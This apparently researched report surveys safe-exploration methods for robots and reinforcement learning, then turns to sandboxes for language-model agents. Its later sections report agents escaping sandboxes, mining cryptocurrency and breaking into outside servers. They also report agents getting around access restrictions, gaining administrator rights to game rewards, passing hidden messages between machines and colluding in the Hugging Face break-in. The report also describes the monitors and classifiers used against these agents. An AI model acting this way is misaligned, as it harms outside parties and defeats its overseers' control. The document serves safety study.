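The last row is Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm, *LoSBO*. For safety, it needs only the maximum rate of change, L, and a limit, E, on the measurement error, not the complexity limit. If a trial at x gives the measurement y, the true value is at least y − E. At a distance d from x, f is then at least y − E − L·d, and LoSBO approves a setting only if this bound is no lower than h. For example, a measurement of 2.3 above the line with an error of at most 0.3 gives the same safe range as before, 0.5 in each direction. The guarantee is certain, not just probable, as long as L and E are correct. They were correct in the tests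 because the researchers had calculated L from the functions, so the zeros in the table don't show what would happen if an engineer got L wrong.

SafeOpt and LoSBO also become impractical with more than about three settings, because they check every combination on a grid. With 50 values per setting, two settings give 2,500 combinations and six give more than 15 billion. Fiedler and colleagues offer a variant that searches without a grid and keeps the same safety guarantee. However, a neural network controller may have thousands of settings or more.

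### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can jump from one safe setting to any other, but a robot has to travel through the places in between. A safe place is therefore useful only if the robot can reach it and leave it safely. A planetary rover, for example, could drive into a crater that it can't climb out of.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents *CoLSafe-MDP*, an algorithm for this situation. Like earlier methods for mobile robots, it adds a place to the safe set only if the robot can get there from the current set and return through places judged safe. The robot then heads for the most uncertain place at the edge of the set. Once uncertainty is low enough across the whole set, the robot stops expanding it and looks for reward inside.

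CoLSafe-MDP's contribution is speed. Updating a Gaussian process with a new measurement takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements so far, so with ten times as much data, each update takes about 1,000 times as long. CoLSafe-MDP instead divides the terrain into squares and estimates the safety of each one from an average of nearby measurements. It keeps running totals for every square, and a new measurement changes only the totals close to it, so updates don't slow down as measurements accumulate.

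Murali and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe square. They assume that the agent starts somewhere safe, knows where every move leads and has a correct limit on how fast safety changes from one square to the next. The second assumption would be false for a rover whose wheels slip.

The researchers tested CoLSafe-MDP on a map of real Martian terrain with 1,600 squares, where any slope steeper than 29° counted as unsafe. Exploring took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. The earlier method entered one unsafe square and CoLSafe-MDP entered none, but this difference is too small to show that CoLSafe-MDP is safer. The paper also reports that CoLSafe-MDP certified nearly three times as many places as safe, but its count of 1,979 is higher than the number of squares on the map, so this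 result is hard to interpret.

However, CoLSafe-MDP needs more measurements because it expands the safe set more cautiously. A real rover would have to drive to take each one, so the trade is worthwhile only if the rover's computer, rather than driving, is the bottleneck.

### Shields

A safe set works best when danger changes gradually from one choice to the next. Engineers can describe sudden dangers better with rules, such as "never jump a red light". In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues enforce such rules with a *shield*, a program that checks the agent's actions before they take effect.

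The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or check the action the agent chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. It interferes only when an action could lead to a broken rule, and the agent otherwise learns as usual. With a shield, the robot on the ledge would have three placements to choose from instead of four, so its random moves would waste battery but never make it fall.

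A shield has to account for what can happen after the next action. Suppose a car is 12 metres from a cliff and driving towards it at 4 metres per second, and each second it can raise or lower its speed by 1. If it speeds up to 5, it will cover 5 metres in the next second, which leaves 7, but it will then need 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 metres to stop. The shield has to forbid this, even though the car is still well away from the edge. It can let the car hold its speed for another second, since that leaves 8 metres and the car would then need 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 to stop.

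To build the shield, the engineer writes the rules in a formal logic that can refer to time, so a rule might require a valve to stay open for at least three seconds. The engineer also supplies a simplified model of the environment. A program treats the rules and the model as a game between the agent and the environment, and finds every state from which the agent can avoid breaking a rule even if the environment makes the worst moves the model allows. The shield then keeps the agent in those states.

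The model can be crude, but it must include everything that could happen. If the car slows by only half a metre per second each second on a wet road, it needs 14 metres to stop from 4 metres per second, so at 12 metres from the edge it is too late to brake. A shield built for dry roads would let the car drive on, so the engineer has to assume the weakest braking the car might have. The car will then brake earlier than necessary on a dry road.

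With correct rules and a sound model, a shield protects the agent from the first step, however badly the agent has learned. The engineer can also change the learning algorithm without rebuilding the shield. The amount of computing depends on the rules and the simplified model, so details that don't affect safety don't increase it. Someone still has to write the rules, and many dangers are hard to describe in logic. For example, a rule against hitting pedestrians needs a system that can recognise a pedestrian.

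### Falling back on a cautious policy

Engineers who can't write such rules may still have a controller that works safely, if not very well. It can serve as a *fallback policy*, which takes over when the agent is about to take an unsafe step. Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that an agent could try any action that a trusted policy could recover from.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) turns this suggestion into an algorithm called *SOOPER*. The fallback policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data. As the agent explores, it learns a model of its environment and estimates how uncertain that model is.

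Before each action, the program adds up the cost of the episode so far. It then estimates how much more cost there would be if the agent took the action and the fallback policy handled everything afterwards. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, with a surcharge wherever the model is uncertain. The agent may act only if

c + γᵗQ(s, a) < d,

where c is the cost so far, Q is the pessimistic estimate, γ is the discount factor and d is the budget. Otherwise the fallback policy acts instead. With γ = 1, a budget of 5 and a cost so far of 2, an action with an estimate of 2.5 is allowed. An action with an estimate of 3.5 would bring the total to 5.5, so the fallback policy takes over.

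The agent does most of its learning inside the model, where it can try dangerous actions without harm. A simulated attempt ends as soon as the fallback policy would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would earn from there. If the fallback policy would earn 20 points and the agent knows a safe route worth 30, it learns to avoid triggering the fallback policy. The agent also earns a bonus for visiting uncertain places. What it learns there makes the estimates less pessimistic, so the program allows more actions later.

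SOOPER explores and pursues reward at the same time, whereas ActSafe explores first and pursues reward only afterwards. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost stays within the budget and the average reward the agent misses per episode shrinks towards zero. The safety guarantee is about average cost, so it is weaker than SafeOpt's guarantee that no trial is unsafe.

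The proof also assumes that the trainer knows a limit on the complexity of the environment, a kind of limit that Fiedler and colleagues say nobody can derive in practice. In the experiments, SOOPER instead measured its uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagreed, so the results show how well the method works but don't test the guarantee.

In five simulated tasks, SOOPER used a fallback policy trained in an environment that behaved differently from the one where it was used. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five, and on each task it got at least about as much reward as any other method that also did so. It also worked on a task where it had to swing up a pole on a cart using only camera images. When the fallback policy was learned from 2 million recorded steps, SOOPER got more reward than the alternatives and stayed within the budget.

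Wendl and colleagues then let SOOPER learn on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 decisions a second. The fallback policy came from a simulator. In five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback policy's reward while its average cost stayed within the limit. Unlike the SPiDR policies, which trained only in simulation, SOOPER kept improving on the real car. Someone still has to put the car back at the start after every attempt, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets as an open problem.

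### A person with a veto

People often recognise danger that they couldn't describe in rules. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play Atari games and replaced any action that was about to cause a catastrophe with a safe one. The agent received a penalty for the action it had chosen.

The researchers counted it as a catastrophe if the paddle went near the bottom of the screen in Pong, if the player shot their own barriers in Space Invaders, or if the bird lost a life on the first level of Road Runner. A person could prevent all of these by stepping in at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier.

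After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over the job of blocking actions. The researchers set it to block too much rather than too little. The game, which they had slowed down for the person, then ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

An agent without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Pong, the blocker also worked on agents it hadn't trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for causing the catastrophe.

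A penalty without blocking was much less effective. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues made the penalty larger than anything the agent could gain, but the agent never completely stopped causing catastrophes. Once it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it rarely received the penalty, and further training gradually overwrote what it had learned. It would then fail, learn again and forget again. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A blocker therefore has to stay in place for as long as the agent keeps learning.

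### Where blocking broke down

In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats an easy part of the first level. An early version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker failed to stop this, probably because its training data contained nothing similar, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no supervision. The agent found the method through random exploration rather than an attempt to deceive the blocker, and training reinforced whatever got through and earned points.

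The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's 20,000 training examples and retrained it. Deaths fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000, compared with one in 200 without any supervision. This is a large improvement, but the new rate would still be disastrous if the deaths were real.

The other difficulty is labour. Saunders and colleagues calculate the time a person has to spend as

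time per decision × decisions per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed.

In Pong, a person spent 0.8 seconds overseeing each decision, and the agent at first attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 decisions, so collecting 120 examples took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 decisions. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year to see the agent reach every ledge it could fall from.

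This kind of supervision therefore takes more human time as agents improve. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the agent seek out catastrophes early on, while a person is there to stop it. Each blocked attempt does almost no harm and gives the blocker an example to learn from. They also suggest calling the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory. This raises the same problem that mentors face, of recognising what is unfamiliar.

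*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes current systems for training real robots in which a person takes control when the robot is in danger or making no progress, and the robot learns from the corrections. Usually the person has to watch constantly and decide when to step in. In the paper's own system, a second learning agent decides when to intervene, what to do and when to give control back. A person can still take over as a last resort.

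### Learning without visiting danger

An agent can avoid unsafe trials if it learns from a source that contains none. Ordinary *offline learning*, which uses a fixed set of recordings, doesn't guarantee this, because the recordings may include accidents and the finished policy may do something that isn't in them.

*Safe-Support Q-Learning*, by Lim, Jeong and Lee, trains an agent on the results of actions chosen by a safe *behaviour policy*. The policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to compare them. The agent can end up better at the task than the policy it learned from.

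The difficulty is that an agent that has never seen a failure has no evidence that anything is dangerous. It may overestimate an action it has never tried, and nothing in its data will correct the mistake. The algorithm therefore ties the new policy to the old one. It chooses an action a in state s with a probability proportional to

π_b(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

where π_b is the behaviour policy with a little extra randomness, Q is the estimated return and λ sets how closely the new policy must follow the old one.

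Suppose the behaviour policy divides its choices almost equally between two safe actions with estimated returns of 2 and 1. A third action, which it never takes, gets a probability of 0.001 from the extra randomness, and the agent wrongly estimates its return at 5. An ordinary greedy agent would always take the third action. With λ = 1, the new policy takes it about 3% of the time and the best safe action about 71% of the time. If the wrong estimate were 10, the new policy would take the third action about 81% of the time. The formula discourages untried actions but doesn't rule them out, so the estimates still have to be reasonable. The algorithm helps keep them reasonable by also using the behaviour policy to calculate Q.

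Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small problems. The first was crossing a frozen lake of 16 squares, some with holes. The agent learned to cross more reliably than the behaviour policy, and it learned faster than standard Q-learning did from the same experience. The second was balancing a pole on a cart. The agent balanced the pole well when the behaviour policy was based on a working controller, and tilted it less than most other methods with similar scores. It was too cautious and did poorly when the behaviour policy was learned from recordings and the range of actions was continuous. The researchers note that a policy learned from safe recordings can still act unsafely when it controls the agent, so they used it only to guide learning and not to collect new experience.

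Like the ledge robot that learns only from records, such an agent can't discover a better method that its source never used. It also can't learn where the danger begins, because it has no data to distinguish an untried safe action from an untried fatal one. If a gust of wind pushes the pole further than it ever leaned in the recordings, the agent has no experience of recovering. SafeOpt can extend its safe set by testing the edge, but an agent limited to recordings needs someone to make new ones.

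### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the trainer needs beforehand | What it guarantees | Largest tests described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | A safe setting and limits on f's rate of change and complexity | Every trial is safe, with high probability | A few settings, as on quadrotors |
| CoLSafe-MDP | A safe starting place, a limit on the rate of change and knowledge of where each move leads | Every place visited is safe, with high probability | A map of 1,600 squares |
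| Shield | Formal rules and a model that includes everything that could happen | No rule is ever broken | Depends on the rules and the model |
| SOOPER | A safe fallback policy and limits on how the environment behaves | The expected cost of every episode is within budget, with high probability | Camera images in simulation and a real race car |
| Human blocking | A person who can see danger in time | None after the classifier takes over | Three Atari games |
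| Safe-support Q-learning | A safe behaviour policy or safe recordings | No unsafe states during training, if the source is safe | A 16-square lake and a pole on a cart |

Wendl and colleagues observe that methods with strong guarantees often struggle with complex tasks, while methods that can handle such tasks usually fail to keep learning safe. SOOPER does better than most on both counts, but its guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's, and its proof depends on limits that are hard to know. An engineer who has two settings to tune and understands the physics well can reasonably use SafeOpt or LoSBO. For a robot that sees through a camera, a fallback policy is more realistic if occasional failures are tolerable.

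All of these methods depend on knowledge that the agent didn't gain by failing in the real world. Some of it comes from physics or rules people already know, and some comes from practice in a setting where failures do less harm, as with ActSafe.

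## Sandboxes for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can run commands, browse websites or use other software. It practises in a sandbox, much as a robot practises in a simulator. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a slide presentation. They also limit what code the model can run.

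### One round of training

Suppose an agent is learning to repair software. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The trainer picks a *task*, such as fixing a program that miscalculates dates in leap years.
2. The system starts a fresh sandbox containing the program and the tools the agent may use.
3. The agent makes an *attempt*. It writes a command, the sandbox runs it and returns the output, and the agent reads the output before writing the next command. A long attempt can take hundreds of commands.
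4. A *grader* scores the result. For a repair, it can run tests that the agent hasn't seen and give 1 point if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Where no such test exists, another language model may do the grading.
5. The *update* adjusts the model to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

The system then resets the environment by deleting the sandbox. The agent explores because its language model samples each word from a probability distribution, so two attempts at the same task usually differ.

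Alibaba trained ROME, an agent for programming and similar work, in sandboxes. *Let It Flow* (2025), ROME's technical paper, describes the three programs involved. ROLL runs the training and uses many environments at once, ROCK runs each environment in a sandbox, and iFlow CLI manages the text that passes between the model and the environment.

A common form of update compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, the program calculates

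Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and changes the model in proportion to Aᵢ. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every A is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. An agent that solves a task 5% of the time has only a 34% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but a 96% chance in 64. Hard tasks therefore take a lot of attempts, and most of them fail. Even a modest run of 200 updates, each with 64 tasks and eight attempts per task, adds up to 102,400 attempts.

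Most of these failures are harmless, because the repair doesn't work, the tests fail and the machine is deleted. But an agent is penalised only for the failures its grader counts, and the grader can leave out some that matter. In Shao (2026), *AI agents are going rogue*, the computer scientist Brad Knox and two coauthors criticise the scoring of the July 2026 test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. They argue that an agent gained nothing by admitting it was stuck, because it failed the question just as it would have if caught cheating. Under such a rule, cheating with a 10% chance of going unnoticed and earning 1 point is worth 0.1 points on average, while an honest admission is worth nothing.

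### Why developers wanted the live internet

AI companies began relying on this kind of training partly because they were running out of text. Shao writes that most early gains came from training models on more human writing, until this brought diminishing returns and free data started to run out.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that imitating people can make an agent competent at many things but can't take it beyond what people already know. They say an agent that acts and observes the results can keep producing new data, and the data improve as the agent does. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

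Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from an action's results, not from a person's opinion of it beforehand. A person who rates a plan without trying it will mark down a good idea that looks wrong, so the agent will never learn that it works.

This argument supports practice in an environment that responds to the agent, but that environment need not be the live internet. AlphaProof's proof checker, for example, runs on ordinary computers, and no mistake in a proof can hurt anyone. Live access is easier to justify when the right answer depends on recent events or on how other people react. It also saves trainers from building websites, since the internet already has millions of working ones. Many agents will work on the internet after release, and practising there removes one source of the sim-to-real gap.

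Silver and Sutton also saw a safety benefit in the time that real experience takes. A new drug still has to go through trials, however quickly an AI system designs it, and such delays slow the system's own improvement. A sandbox removes these delays wherever it can replace real experience, because a trainer can run thousands of copies of it at once.

### Four substitutes for the live world

The most common substitute for a working computer is an isolated machine with *snapshots*, saved copies of its entire contents. Loading a snapshot undoes any damage to the machine itself. If the agent deletes the project it was supposed to repair, the trainer loses only a few seconds. But the machine lacks most of what surrounds a real one, such as colleagues editing the same files or customers who depend on the database.

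In *DeepSWE*, Luo, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a model on isolated machines, using about 4,500 programming problems. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of 500 real software problems, rose from 23% to 42%. The result is good evidence that practice on some bugs helps with others. But because the test problems also run on isolated machines, it doesn't show how careful the agent would be with a company's live system.

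Copies of websites let an agent practise actions that would affect other people on the real sites. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes a working shop, a discussion forum and a site where programmers share code. An agent can place a large order there without spending any money, or post an insult that nobody reads.

In *WebAgent-R1* (2025), Wei, Yao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on these copies to raise a small model's success rate from 8.5% to 44.8%. But they trained and tested the model on the same few sites, so some of the improvement may come from learning their layouts. Somebody has to build each copy, as with hand-built robot simulators. The copies also lack the other users, redesigns and blocks on automated visitors that an agent meets on real sites.

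Stored web pages offer far more variety because a program can collect them automatically. They suit agents that mostly search and read. An agent can open the same page a million times without slowing down anyone's server, and the page will be the same each time, so two attempts are easy to compare. But stored pages can't show how the site would have responded to an action such as filling in a form, and they go out of date.

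Stored pages also don't include the search engine, so the trainer has to supply one, and the choice affects how well an agent performs. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests research agents on a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of its questions correctly with a traditional search program and 70.1% with a more modern one. An agent trained with one search tool may therefore learn habits that work poorly with another.

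A trainer can also have a second language model imitate the agent's tools. When the agent sends a search or a command, the second model makes up a plausible response. This lets the agent practice actions that would be slow or expensive with the real tools, and it lets the trainer create rare situations, such as a payment that fails halfway.

*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced a search engine with a language model that imitated one. The imitator wrote both useful and misleading web pages, and the share of misleading ones grew during training. Agents trained with a 14-billion-parameter imitator answered questions slightly better than agents trained with the real search engine. About 64,000 searches cost $71 in computing, compared with $587 for the real service. But the imitator was given the correct answer to each question, so the trainers had to know the answers already.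 On a question that nobody has answered, the imitator would have to write pages without a known answer, and the agent might learn to rely on them even if they were wrong.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to whole environments, including websites. On tasks where ordinary reinforcement learning is possible but resource-intensive, agents that practised only with the imitator did as well as those that practised in the real environment. Some further practice in the real environment improved them again, and this took far fewer real interactions than usual. Similarly, in robotics, a policy trained in a simulator is a good starting point for learning on a real machine.

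An imitated tool has the same weakness as a learned world model. It can accept a command that the real tool would reject, or respond as if a file the agent deleted ten steps earlier still existed. An agent that earns reward from such an error will learn to rely on it. The agent's failures still do little harm as long as the model imitating the tool produces only text, because no real command runs.

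### Failures that got out

All four substitutes limit the harm from failures only if the agent stays inside them. *Let It Flow* reports that ROME got outside its sandbox and that a firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged traffic from the training servers. Some of that traffic came from attempts to reach other parts of the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The researchers at first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. When the alarms kept recurring, they compared the times of the alarms with their training records and found that the agent's commands had caused the traffic. The agent had diverted processors from training to mining, although it had not been told to do so and did not need to for any of its tasks.

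The researchers interpret the behaviour as a side effect of letting an agent use tools freely while it learns to maximise reward. That may be right, but mining didn't help the agent finish its tasks, so it isn't obvious what taught it to mine. Of the four conditions for cheap failure, containment broke down first. The people running the training also didn't notice the failure until a firewall alerted them. The trainer paid for the computing and faced possible legal trouble, whereas the same behaviour on an isolated machine would have wasted only a little electricity.

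A sandbox can also be connected to the internet without anyone knowing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. A model that believed the instructions would have concluded that it couldn't harm anyone.

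Anthropic found three of the cases in about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That is one in 47,000, and at that rate a training run of 102,400 attempts would produce about two. Ordinary tasks should be much less risky than tests that ask for hacking, but with so many attempts, a failure has to be extremely rare before a trainer can ignore it.

Anthropic didn't discover the fourth case, from January 2026, until August because its first search had missed a set of records. It then scanned 481 million records, including many from reinforcement learning. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is evidence that sandboxes contain the great majority of failures, but not proof that they contain all of them, because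 the earlier search had also seemed complete.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a further review of recent internal tests. Models had taken advantage of several misconfigured settings in their sandboxes, but none had compromised an outside system. The company also added a classifier that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is similar to the shield on a robot, except that a shield applies exact rules and a classifier can make mistakes.

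### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions deals with less serious failures during tests and internal use. They fall into four categories:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website, as in the case of the Philadelphia police
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access code
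- getting around limits on Claude's own tool for fetching web pages.

The cases that Anthropic describes in detail came from ordinary work such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms. Some involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, and it considers the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

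Anthropic calls most of this behaviour *persistence*. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Trainers often want persistence in a sealed sandbox, because an agent that gives up after the first error will solve few hard tasks. But on the live internet, the obstacle may be there because its owner wants to keep visitors out.

Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, for example by naming the systems involved, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But people give agents vague instructions every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and classifiers. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring worked.

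The suspension makes these evaluations safer but possibly less informative. A model that would misuse a real website can't do so on a stored page, so a test without live access may miss the behaviour that Anthropic discovered when models had live access. The company can recover some of that information by testing on copies of websites, if it copies the right ones.

### OpenAI takes its training offline

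After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, and checked each one before restarting it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release.

OpenAI redesigned its controls during this period so that breaking into one part of the system would not be enough to reach the internet. It removed potentially vulnerable shared services and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious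 activity appearing in this system. In the most serious cases, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

An agent that issues a command every second could carry out 3,600 commands in the hour before anyone stopped it. Monitoring with this delay can limit a slow failure, but limiting a fast one also requires a barrier.

On 20 September, a model reached the internet because of another misconfiguration. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspended its main training for almost two weeks. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, proposes requiring developers to document their safeguards before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. It takes the idea from aviation and nuclear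 power, but concedes that arguments about AI models can't yet be as rigorous.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, announced that the company's most advanced models would train without live internet access. They now use a large indexed collection of stored web content and simulated versions of the internet. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the live internet* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article, gives the company's reasons. OpenAI does not think that alignment research and monitoring are good enough yet to justify live access. It also doubts the security of the internet itself, which no AI company can fix alone. Even a perfectly monitored agent can do a lot of damage in a few seconds if the systems it reaches are easy to break into.

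OpenAI tested the new arrangement by telling its strongest models to break out of it. The models used hundreds of billions of tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads and writes. Kitson reports that some models escaped from their sandboxes and others passed messages between machines that were supposed to be isolated from each other. OpenAI built systems to detect hidden communication and wrote fixes for several widely used open-source programs. Other developers can now use those fixes.

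Deliberately letting agents attack a sandbox is a form of safe exploration, as long as a second barrier surrounds it. Each escape then leads to a repair instead of a break-in. But the test reveals only weaknesses that today's models can find, and training is meant to produce a more capable model. OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get around its security, but accepts that future models may discover unknown weaknesses.

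OpenAI has since shortened its response time. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, requires work to stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. For research work, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. At one command per second, a model could run 35 commands in that time instead of thousands, though the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice the problem.

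### What isolation costs

Until recently, people who worked at these companies considered isolation impractical. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said in October that separating data centres from the internet would require research teams to be "embedded inside of data centers in Iowa or wherever else around the world", according to Ammon News. He wasn't convinced that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

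An anonymous OpenAI security engineer had made a related point in September, when people asked why the company couldn't simply unplug its models. Thousands of researchers build and modify the training environments, which need tools and resources from many fields. Every connection to them is useful to somebody, so anyone who removes one has to replace it or stop the work that depends on it.

OpenAI's change a few weeks later doesn't quite refute Adler or the engineer. Adler was talking about cutting off whole data centres, including the researchers' own connections. OpenAI cut off the models in training but kept some outside connections for monitoring and testing, because it considers complete isolation unfeasible for now. Keeping those connections makes the rest of the isolation practical, but each one needs protection. The engineer's objection also remains strong, because the September misconfiguration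 happened after OpenAI had spent weeks tightening its controls.

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many training and evaluation jobs had yet to move to the new environments, and the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing that the monitored models used.

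However, some of this cost comes from the failures, not the precautions. The training that OpenAI lost after 20 September, for example, resulted from one misconfiguration. A developer comparing live with offline training would have to count the expected cost of such interruptions, and any harm to outsiders, against live training. Competition complicates the choice, since a company that isolates its models bears the whole expense while everyone on the internet shares the benefit. Adler's doubt about a company doing this unilaterally has less force now that both OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted live access, though Anthropic's announcement covered evaluations, not training.

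It is still unclear whether models learn as well from stored content as from live sites. *ZeroSearch* offers encouraging evidence because it compares an imitated search engine directly with a real one, but its agents were small and its questions had known answers. A frontier model that has to book a journey or negotiate with a supplier needs to learn from responses that no stored page contains. To measure how much it loses by training on stored content, a developer would have to train the same model both ways, including the risky live training, and compare the results on live tasks. A cheaper test is to train offline first, then add a small amount of supervised practice on real sites whose owners have agreed to it. If that practice brings little improvement, the stored content was probably good enough for those tasks.

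## Whether habits learned where failure is cheap are safe elsewhere

Training agents offline makes their failures cheaper, but the finished agents will still work with real files, money and customers. An agent that has practised for millions of attempts in places where nothing it broke mattered might keep the habits it formed there. This worry rests on three claims:

1. Training strengthens whatever earned reward, including tactics the trainer would have forbidden.
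2. Where failures do no damage, reckless tactics often go unpenalised, so some of them earn reward.
3. The agent later uses the same tactics where failures do serious damage.

The first claim follows from the way trainers update language-model agents. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a repair that is impossible because a file is missing. In seven it reports that it can't finish, and scores 0. In the eighth it breaks into the grader's files, copies the expected answer and scores 1. The average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each attempt's weight in the update is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so the update strengthens the break-in with a weight of +2.65 and weakens each honest report with a weight of −0.38. If the grader had detected the break-in and scored it −1, the weights would have been −2.65 and +0.38.

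A trainer can penalise a break-in even if it hurt nobody, so failures that do little damage don't have to teach an agent recklessness. They do make recklessness easier to miss, though. Engineers notice when a robot wrecks itself, but a break-in on a disposable machine may be recorded only in a log that nobody reads.

### What training rewarded

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes two cases in which training rewarded the wrong behavior. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a weakness in the setup that let it reach the original program, copied it and earned a reward. Another agent had to set a particular time for a post on a practice social media site, but the site didn't allow this. The agent searched its environment, gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and also earned a reward.

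OpenAI then searched the reasoning that its models had written during training. In one of the training runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the break-in, this kind of probing became more common as the run went on. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious ones, such as those sharing data with agents that weren't meant to have it, became much more common.

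It is hard to say exactly which shortcuts a trainer should penalise. Most of the cheating OpenAI found was looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history, which a good programmer might also do. Tasks that nobody can complete as intended are a clearer problem. OpenAI tries to repair them, but says it can't ensure every task is solvable at the scale of its training.

Anthropic believes that training environments that reward cheating, or that are impossible without it, cause a disproportionate share of misbehaviour. In February 2026 it threw away three days of training on one model, which had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating. Even then, human reviewers sometimes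 dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Reckless tactics can therefore earn reward even at companies that look for them.

### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym, the evaluation that led to the break-in, tests whether an agent can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Some of the behaviour had appeared in training two months earlier. OpenAI traces it to tasks with missing files. On 8 May, an agent tried and failed to get files it needed from the internet through the internal server for installing software. On 12 May, another left a note on that server asking whether anyone had the file it needed. Other agents found the notes and added their own. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about in early July, but when the evaluations resumed, agents found a new way to leave messages on the server. These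 agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier notes were there. From 11 to 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that the agents could also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion when OpenAI let them work longer.

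Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began soon joined it. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they wanted to help the other agents and thought the results would be useful.

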